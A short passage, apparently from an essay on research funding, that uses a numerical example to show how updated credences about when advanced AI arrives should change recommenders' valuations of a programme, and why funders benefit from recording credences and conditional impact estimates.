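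If AI fails the test of its research ability, the short camp's credence in late arrival rises from 20% to 43%, so it should raise its value for the programme to 4.3. The other recommender should raise theirs only to 2.1. A funder that had recorded only the two values could not predict these changes, and would have to ask everyone for new curves after each important piece of evidence. If it had also asked for their credences in early arrival and their estimates of how much good each grant would do in either case, it could update the values itself.
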